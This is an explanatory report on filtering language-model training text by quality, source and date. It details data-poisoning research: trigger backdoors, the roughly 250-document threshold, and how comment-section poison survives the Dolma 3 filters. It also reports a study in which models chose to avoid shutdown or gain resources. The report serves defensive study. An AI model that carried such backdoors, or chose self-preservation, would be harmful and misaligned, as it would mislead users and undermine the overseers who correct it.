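# Filtering language-model training text by quality, source and date, and what forged dates do to the defence

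## What is a contaminated training corpus, and what is a date filter for?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers measure training text in tokens. The model learns to predict during pretraining, the first stage of its training. At every position in a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus, it gives each possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. In symbols, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for who wrote the text, when, or why, so pretraining uses a forged memoir in the same way as a page of Darwin.

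Much of the text comes from the web. A crawler, a program that follows links, saves copies of the pages it reaches. Extraction software strips out code, menus and images and keeps the words. Filters drop pages that are in the wrong language, look like spam or seem badly written. Deduplication removes repeated pages and passages. The developer then converts the remaining text into tokens and trains the model on them.

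Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes it as a collection going back to 2008 that gains a new snapshot roughly once a month. It covers only publicly accessible pages, so sites behind a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented. Each page has a record with the full HTML and a separate file with only the body text. According to *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a blog post about planted text, two filtered versions of Common Crawl made up 82% of the training mix for LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023. Anyone can publish text on the open web where a crawler will find it.

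### Poison, machine text and late text

In this report, contamination means text in a corpus that the developer would exclude if they could recognise it. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, points out that AI developers usually use the word to mean that benchmark questions have leaked into the training data. That is a separate problem, and it distorts the test scores more than it harms the model.

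Poison is text that somebody places in a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. The blog post on planted text describes a small demonstration in which the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained to answer questions using a public set of 51,760 question-and-answer pairs. The set also included 100 copies of one extra pair, about 0.2% of the examples, in which a user asks how to hack a neighbour's wifi and the answer recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The resulting model recommended the app for the wifi question, for reworded versions of it, and even when the user wanted a flight to New York. With ten copies the effect was not consistent. This was fine-tuning, a short later stage of training, on a small and tidy dataset, whereas a page planted on the web has to survive filtering and then compete with billions of others. Even so, a surprisingly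 small number of documents can be enough in pretraining too. A more careful attacker would also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present, so that ordinary use of the model gives no sign of it.

Unwanted AI-generated text mostly gets into a training corpus by accident. For example, a shop publishes product advice written by a chatbot, a crawler saves the page, and a later model trains on it. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in one in ten pages sampled from July 2026. The definition specifies "unwanted" because developers also generate training text deliberately. The usual worry about the accidental kind is model collapse, a gradual loss of variety in models that learn from the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues give an example in which 1% of people wear red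 hats, 99% wear blue ones, and a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. The chance that all 20 wear blue is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the model will most likely never mention a red hat. Its output then joins the web, red hats become rarer there, and the next sample is even less likely to contain one.

Text from after an intended cutoff is contamination if the developer needs a model that hasn't seen later events, even when the text is honest, well written and written entirely by people. Suppose a researcher trains a model on text up to 31 December 2019 to test how well it would have forecast the events of 2020. If the corpus includes a single news page naming the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, that page gives away an answer. This is usually called temporal leakage.

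These problems call for different defences because they are detected in different ways and because the developer can tolerate different amounts of each. AI-generated text has statistical patterns that a detector can pick up. Some of it will slip through, but the harm depends roughly on its share of the corpus, so a filter that removes most of it prevents most of the harm. An attacker who writes poisoned text can study the filter and revise the text until it passes, and even a small amount may be enough for the attack to succeed. A quality filter can't identify late text, because a good article from 2021 reads much like a good article from 2019. Only the text's date, or the events it mentions, can show that it should be excluded.

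### The reasoning behind a date filter

A date filter keeps text from before a chosen day, the cutoff date, and drops the rest without judging what it says. The argument for it is short:

1. Contamination of a given kind did not exist before time T.
2. This text existed, in its present wording, before T.
3. Therefore this text is free of that kind of contamination.

The argument is valid, and its advantage is that nobody has to recognise the contamination. A detector has to be updated for every new model and trick, whereas a cutoff at T works even against methods that nobody has thought of yet. The drawback is that the filter discards all text from after T, including text that is not contaminated.

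People who make this argument about AI text nearly always compare it with steel. Steelmaking blows air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, the air carried traces of radioactive fallout that ended up in the metal. Even these traces disturbed radiation detectors and some medical instruments. Makers of such equipment therefore looked for low-background steel, meaning steel from before the tests, and found much of it in sunken warships, including the German fleet scuttled in 1919. Maurice Chiodo, one of Burden's co-authors, explained the comparison in an interview quoted by Landymore in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*: "you need something that happened before a certain date".

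The cutoff date for AI text is unusually clear. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports on a study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University that found the share of new websites with AI-generated text was essentially zero before that release. The study's baseline is short, since its samples began only in August 2022, but Pew Research Center's samples go back to January 2021. The open detector Pew used flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, but a stronger commercial detector put the figure very low, and Pew treats the 1% as mostly false alarms. Programs could write passable paragraphs before ChatGPT, so a careful developer might still prefer an earlier year.

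The comparison with steel is weaker in other ways too. A buyer who doubts a piece of old steel can measure its radioactivity with a detector, so the ship's history hardly matters. No instrument is that reliable for text, so filters have to rely much more on the date. Fallout also faded enough after the 1963 treaty banned weapons tests in the atmosphere that new steel now serves for most purposes, while the share of AI text on the web is still rising. Finally, the contamination of steel was unintentional. Nobody was stamping radioactive steel with an old foundry mark to get it into hospitals, but someone trying to poison a training corpus has good reason to backdate text.

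John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who was then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, registered a web domain named after low-background steel in March 2023, according to The Register's *The launch of ChatGPT polluted the world forever*, from June 2025. He used the site to list sources of data compiled before AI text spread, and it became widely known when he wrote about it on his blog in June 2025. In a discussion of that post on the forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, he said the aim was to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made". He did not seem especially alarmed about training on machine output. He recalled that POPFile, an email filter he wrote in the early 2000s, worked well when it retrained on its own classifications, provided it was fairly certain of them. People can want a record of human writing without believing that models will collapse,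 and others in the discussion wanted one for linguistics.

Linguistics has already lost one resource, wordfreq, a software library that estimated how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, drawing on Wikipedia, books, news, social media and web text. Its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024, leaving a snapshot of language up to 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how humans have used language since 2021. Speer's example is "delve", a word that ChatGPT used so often that, by one researcher's analysis, its overall frequency rose about tenfold. Pew later found that words typical of AI writing, such as "delve", "interplay" and "testament", rose from about 12 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to about 26 at the start of 2026. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted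 the data’* reports Speer's view that older web spam was manageable and often easy to identify, whereas the new text passes for real language.

AI text was not the only reason wordfreq ended. Twitter and Reddit had begun to charge for data that used to be free, and Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI. The end of wordfreq is therefore evidence of how one experienced corpus builder judged the web after 2021, but not a reliable measure of the damage. It does show that a moderate amount of machine text can make a corpus useless for some purposes. A chatbot trained on text that overuses "delve" can still work, but a table of human word frequencies no longer measures human usage once machine text is mixed in.

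### Different purposes, different years

A developer who wants to avoid AI text will set the cutoff around 2022. Speer's data stops at 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Burden and colleagues use 2022 as the dividing line, but think text from 2024 might also be clean enough for training, partly because future tools may be able to remove the relatively crude AI writing of that time. How strict the cutoff should be depends on how much AI text is acceptable for the intended use.

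There is no such line for poisoned text, because nobody announced the first attempt to plant text for language models to learn from, and a successful attempt would have gone unnoticed. The best estimate is when somebody would first have had a reason to try, probably in 2019 or 2020, when models trained on web text began to attract attention. Old training data protected developers for a while, almost by accident. The newest Common Crawl snapshot in LLaMA's training data dated from 2020, and OpenAI's models of the same period had a stated cutoff of 2021. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* observes that these models had therefore mostly not read later web text, but that this could not go on forever because users want to talk about recent events.

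Sellers tend to conflate the two purposes. Jacobs, in *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books*, describes a company, ISBNdb, that offers to buy used books for AI developers in lots of up to a million. Booksellers have noticed the bulk orders, but nobody has confirmed which AI companies, if any, are behind them. ISBNdb's advertising presents print from before 2022 as free of both AI-generated text and "modern poisoning tools". The company is very nearly right about AI text. It is certainly right about poison for a book printed in 1990, when there was no large language model to poison, but only probably right for one printed in 2021.

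When a date filter is meant to keep a model ignorant of later events, the researcher chooses the cutoff to suit the question, and so knows exactly when the contamination starts. The cutoff might be the end of 2019 for forecasts of 2020, or 1900 for a model meant to know only what a reader in that year could have known. A sufficiently early cutoff would serve all of these purposes at once, but each additional year excluded also removes a great deal of clean text.

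Whatever the cutoff year, a date filter works only if each document that passes it existed in its present wording before the cutoff. The evidence for this is often thin. Only about 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their HTML, and a corpus built from Common Crawl's text-only files doesn't contain even that field. Burden and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change. One participant in the Hacker News discussion thought that, ideally, people would have been putting cryptographic timestamps on all available data since about 2015, which would have settled the age of each text, but nobody did this for most of the web. The lack of proof may not matter very much for AI text, since a shop that publishes a chatbot's product advice has little reason to backdate the page, but a poisoner who knows about the cutoff has a strong reason to do so. Before relying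 on a date filter, a developer therefore needs evidence that each text that passes it is as old as its stated date.

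## How much harm can contaminated text do?

How much evidence of a document's age a developer should require depends on how much harm a bad document can do if it gets through. In experiments with the simplest kind of poison, the number of documents needed to do harm was in the low hundreds. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for AI-generated text, and they dispute whether ordinary amounts of it do a model much harm.

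### A few hundred poisoned documents

Researchers studying pretraining poisoning used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would have to write more poisoned text and get it crawled. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their corpora grew.

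The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computation, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

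The backdoor was crude. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p from the pretraining formula, so fluent text scores low and random text scores high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

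The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. Although the poison was over twenty times more dilute in the largest model's corpus, it worked at least as well there. Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and its published curves show that the smallest model learned the 250-document backdoor last and most weakly. Doubling the clean text for a model of a given size also made little difference. A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to weaken the backdoor.

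In the follow-up experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, and success still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones the attack required. Somewhat reassuringly for defenders, Pythia's backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

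Souly and colleagues left a good deal untested. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and commercial developers often use far more text per parameter than even the doubled runs did. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and according to Anthropic, earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the corpus, without first passing them through curation. The pretraining experiments stopped before post-training, when a developer turns a next-token predictor into a chatbot.

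Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already studied the post-training stage in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then gave the models standard post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of answers, from which a model learns to prefer the better one. They assumed that the attacker did not know how the developer would format conversations, so the poisoned documents imitated the chat formats of five other models. They tested attacks with four different aims.

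| Aim | Intended behaviour | Trigger? | Result after post-training, at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses were gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, including any private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written attack did |
| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
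| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the gibberish attack. The attack still survived post-training at 0.001% of the training text, or about a million tokens, but had no clear effect at a tenth of that. The threshold was therefore between 100,000 and a million tokens. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between roughly 170,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). The two results agree fairly well, although the documents were of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues could not have determined whether the attack needs a fixed amount of poisoned text or a fixed percentage, because all their models read the same amount of text.

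The failure of the jailbreaking attack is only slightly reassuring, because the poisoned models did react to the trigger, often by producing incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which received about 5% of a full training run, were not capable enough to learn to give coherent harmful answers. Belief manipulation seems the most worrying of the four attacks, since it needs no trigger and reaches every user who asks about the subject. Many companies would also like a chatbot to recommend their products. But the attack worked with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, which here means 100 million tokens. Neither group showed that a few hundred documents can change what a model recommends.

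A poisoning attack is much harder to defend against if it needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the corpus. Suppose k poisoned documents must reach the model and a filter catches a share q of those the attacker publishes. The attacker then has to publish about k/(1 − q) documents. If k is 250 and the filter catches 99%, that is 25,000 pages, which one person with a script can produce. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of a billion-document corpus, k would be a million and the attacker would have to publish 100 million pages to get past the same filter. A larger corpus would raise the 100 million but not the 25,000, and would give the attacker more places to publish. This calculation assumes that each page has an independent chance of getting through. A filter that could detect the attack's technique would catch all 25,000 pages, and publishing more of them wouldn't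 help.

Anthropic takes a calmer view of its own result, arguing that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting a chosen document into a corpus, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. It also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can inspect the corpus and the model afterwards. The point about access seems right, and it is why the rules for admitting documents matter so much. The advantage of moving second is less certain, because the developer needs some idea of what to look for, and a backdoor has no visible effect without its trigger.

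### Who is trying

People are already publishing text that appears to be meant for models. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages, apparently for very few human readers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. At a guessed average of 500 tokens per article, that is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.1% of a corpus of 1.8 trillion. Zhang and colleagues shifted their models' beliefs with the same share of contaminated text, although deduplication would shrink the network's share because much of its output is repetitive. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But several of the chatbots linked to Pravda pages, which suggests that they found the claims by searching the web while answering, and clean training data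 would not prevent that.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models. Its anonymous organisers, who say they work in the AI industry, ask website owners to feed crawlers corrupted text, mostly computer code with subtle errors. These errors have no trigger and have to compete with a great deal of correct code, so the 250-document result doesn't obviously apply to them.

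In both cases the evidence concerns what people have published. Nobody has publicly shown that either campaign changed a model through its training data.

### How much AI-generated text there is

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 23.6% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

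Detectors make too many mistakes for a simple count of flagged pages to be reliable. If a detector flags a share s of AI pages and a share e of human pages, and θ is the true share of AI pages, then the share it flags overall is f = θs + (1 − θ)e, which gives θ = (f − e)/(s − e). To estimate e, the researchers ran their detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a false alarm. The main detector, an open version of a commercial product called Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To estimate s, they used collections of text of known origin. In one large English collection, the detector caught 72% of the AI-written texts. At these English rates, a flagged share of 25% would mean a true share of about 30%, so the correction can raise an estimate as well as lower it. The researchers' full model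 also adds a second detector for pages with English text, uses separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page, and allows for one shift in the detectors' accuracy after 2021.

Estimated prevalence rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, from a starting level of about 2%. That starting level is probably too high, since Pangram's stronger commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. The estimate grew by 0.2 points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

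*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted whole sites and classified a site only after scoring 15 of its pages. The share of sites with mostly machine-written prose rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. The paper treats both figures as lower bounds because its detector misses much of what the newest models write.

These estimates are about double the one in ten that Pew found for English pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for detector error. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little text. They calculate that without this step the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, which explains only part of the gap. Their figure is a little less certain than its interval of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. Most changes to the model's assumptions kept the estimate between 22% and 24%, but it rose to 27.7% when they assumed that detector accuracy had stayed constant,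 though that version fitted the data much worse.

The contaminated share of a training corpus can differ from the quarter found across pages. A page counts even if a person wrote it and a chatbot only tidied it up. The share runs from 11.6% on the best-connected domains to 27.5% on the least connected, so how much a developer takes in depends on which sites the corpus draws on most.

### Whether AI-generated text makes models worse

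The dispute goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned the next model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations, until the output was nonsense. The damage was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data.

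Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the damage comes from throwing the real data away. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from n samples with variance σ², and the next generation's samples are centred on that estimate. Each generation adds a new error with variance σ²/n. If the new samples replace the old ones, the errors add up, and after T generations the variance is Tσ²/n, which grows without limit. If the new samples join the old ones, generation k supplies only 1/k of the pool, so its error counts for only 1/k as much. The variance is then (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²), which stays below 1.65σ²/n however many generations pass. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression and found the same pattern in small language models.

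Later theory supports both points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a proof that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data fully replace real data. It also contains a result in which keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better.

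The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. The proof of strong collapse concerns whether more data keeps reducing the error. An error can stay bounded even if more data won't remove it. The results can seem contradictory partly because researchers have used "model collapse" for several different failures.

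Experiments with deliberately made synthetic text have found less harm than the theory predicts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that a single round of training on such text did not necessarily hurt models, and that the right kind in the right proportion brought substantial benefits, although textbook-style text showed signs of collapse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output, their strong skills could improve while their weak ones declined. An average score can hide that decline.

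In these experiments the researchers knew which text was synthetic. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies for collapse assume control of the training loop, knowledge of which model generated the text, or labels for the text. A developer who crawls the web usually has none of these.

The closest thing to a direct test on web text is in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 report on building a large open corpus from Common Crawl. The team trained small models on individual snapshots and compared them. The most recent snapshots did well, even though a rough measure of synthetic text had risen steeply in them. The team concluded that such a simple test could not show whether the synthetic text was helping. Newer snapshots differ from older ones in other ways, and they may contain more leaked benchmark questions. The comparison also stops in early 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate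 that the share of .com pages containing AI-generated text rose from 7% at that time to 29.5% by August 2026.

On this evidence, a web corpus with a moderate amount of AI-generated text can still produce a good model, so a filter that misses some of that text is probably good enough for general training. This may not be true of a corpus that is mostly AI-generated. The best-supported remedy is to keep plenty of human-written text, so developers need to know which text is human-written. It is easiest to find in old web snapshots.

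### Text about misbehaving AI

Some text may do harm because of its subject, regardless of who wrote it or why. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) asked whether a model that reads about misbehaving AI systems becomes more likely to misbehave. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. Then they told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad. The bad action always offered some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

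| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had language models write the extra documents around the article questions, and held out the textbook questions to test whether any effect would spread to them. Only the effect of the good examples spread. Adding good examples also worked far better than removing the existing discussion, which required the filter to flag 9.3% of the pretraining text. A filter that dropped all machine-written text would have removed the good examples.

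Part of the effect remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version trained with good examples. Surprisingly, the version trained with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later. These results are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, and a model that picks the right option might not act on it when it has real tools and a long task.

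A cutoff before ChatGPT's release would remove much of the recent commentary on dangerous AI but leave decades of science fiction about hostile computers. The filter in this experiment also had to cover characters such as HAL 9000.

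## What do quality filters and content classifiers catch?

Developers discard far more web text than they keep for training language models, and a poisoned page has to get through the same process. Commercial developers publish little about how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has released the data and code behind its open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for its latest models.

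### The Dolma 3 pipeline

About three-quarters of the corpus comes from Common Crawl. The team took 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024, and used Resiliparse to extract the readable text from each page's HTML. The table shows how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step | What it measures | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Which parts of the HTML hold readable text | 252.6 billion |
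| Rules and language identification | Web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, likelihood of being English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Whether another document has identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Overlap with other documents | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Whether a passage of 500 bytes or more occurs elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
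| Selection by topic and quality | Subject, and resemblance to chosen examples | 3.15 billion |

The rules are crude and remove the most documents. They drop a page if its address is on a list of spam and adult sites, if it is very short or very long, or if it has too many symbols, too few letters or too much repetition. A small classifier then drops pages that don't appear to contain English. The last rules apply to single sentences and come from an earlier multilingual corpus, MADLAD-400. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), they pick out, for example, sentences with fewer than 20 or more than 500 characters, and longer sentences in which over half the words start with a capital letter.

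The next step is to remove near-duplicates, which are pages that share most of their short word sequences. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Billions of documents are too many to compare pair by pair, so the team used MinHash to give each one a compact fingerprint and checked only documents with matching fingerprints. From each group they kept the copy that Common Crawl had captured most recently. This step is a real obstacle to somebody who posts one text ten thousand times, but much less of one to somebody who has a language model write ten thousand versions.

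The quality classifier uses fastText, a simple, fast method that scores a document from the words in it. Ettinger and colleagues trained it on examples of good and poor text. The good examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms, plus three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The poor examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. The score therefore estimates how much a page reads like a helpful answer. OpenAI's models wrote most of the text in the three chat collections, so nothing in the training would lead the classifier to score AI-generated text lower, and it may well score it higher.

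Within each of 24 topics, the team ranked pages by score, dropped the lowest and repeated the highest. In one example, they dropped the bottom 40% and included the top 5% seven times. A poisoned page that scored well enough would be repeated too, though seven copies of one page may have less effect than seven different poisoned pages.

Each of these steps classifies a page by its text, and sometimes its address, so an honest mistake and a deliberate lie that use the same words get the same result. The way developers choose their filters doesn't help either. Ettinger and colleagues chose their mix of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing their test scores. A backdoor that has no effect without its trigger doesn't lower these scores, so a pipeline can improve for years by this standard without getting better at catching backdoors.

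### Poison in the comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much poison would get through this pipeline. The attacker they had in mind owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. A script posts comments under other people's articles, and a crawler saves the comments along with the article. Their estimate, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

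P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in the saved copies, not on the live sites, with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 tools. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still held one, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality threshold, so 5.5% passed all three. The estimated probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

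To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's script would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages. It could skip the 96.6% of those pages that have no comment section, and would post about 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, comments. However, in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If such pages survive filtering at the same rate as the rest, an attacker who never registered anywhere would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them, which is still feasible for an automated script.

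The filters removed poisoned pages only slightly more often than clean ones. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. A short comment changes the score of a long page very little, so whether the page passes depends mostly on the rest of its text. This also limits what an attacker can gain by revising the comment. When the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. One comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score nearly 300 times the threshold for the page's topic.

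Advertisements, by contrast, failed as a way to insert text into training data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertiser's text in them, because scripts load advertisements after the page itself. Text extraction blocks this route, although nobody designed it as a security measure.

The 0.13% is a rough estimate. Graf and colleagues checked, on a private copy of the blogging software WordPress, that an automated comment shows up in the extracted text, but their estimate leaves out the spam filters and moderators on real sites. It also describes a single pipeline, and commercial crawlers may visit different pages and filter them differently. A more serious problem is that the 6,300 comments differ in content from the 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents each held hundreds of tokens of gibberish, whereas the comments that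 passed the filters were a few dozen words of fluent English, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would affect a model.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of fluent comments separately, by mixing them straight into the training text of five small models, which read about 40 tokens per parameter. Each comment favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the comments did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations.

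| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lower rate, 0.001% of the training text, the effect before tuning grew with model size. That rate amounted to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Instruction tuning then removed most of the bias, especially from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Zhang, Rando and colleagues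 had found a consistent bias after post-training at the same rate, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so how much bias tuning removes may depend on the tuning recipe as well as on model size.

The poisoned comments in the table had labels marking a user and an assistant, and a filter could easily look for those labels. Comments without labels worked about as well before tuning, but at 1.3 billion parameters their effect vanished after tuning.

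These results make the attack look considerably harder. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments in the corpus. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post some 260,000 comments, far more than 250 documents, to shift the tuned model by about two points. A campaign with a large budget might still try it.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph of pages that had already passed the filters in the style of Wikipedia. Planted random characters survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers planted for a jailbreak survived in 70%, but the trigger phrase meant to release them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems to defend well against backdoors that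 depend on an odd string of characters, which is the kind that needs the fewest documents, but it defends poorly against propaganda because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

A developer could also strip out comments during extraction, but this would remove the useful ones too. Comments also complicate date filtering, because a new comment can appear under an old article.

### Text from anti-crawler tools

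In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed text that people had already put on the web to obstruct AI companies, so they had less need to simulate an attack. Some of the text came from the Poison Fountain campaign, which supplies prose as well as faulty code. The rest came from tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit, Nepenthes, picks each word based on what tends to follow the words before it, which produces meaningless paragraphs made of normal-sounding phrases.

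People on Reddit had disclosed eight web addresses that were serving such text. In the Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 different documents from three of these addresses, including 495 from the Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so these documents are not evidence that the many website owners Poison Fountain hoped to recruit have had any effect.

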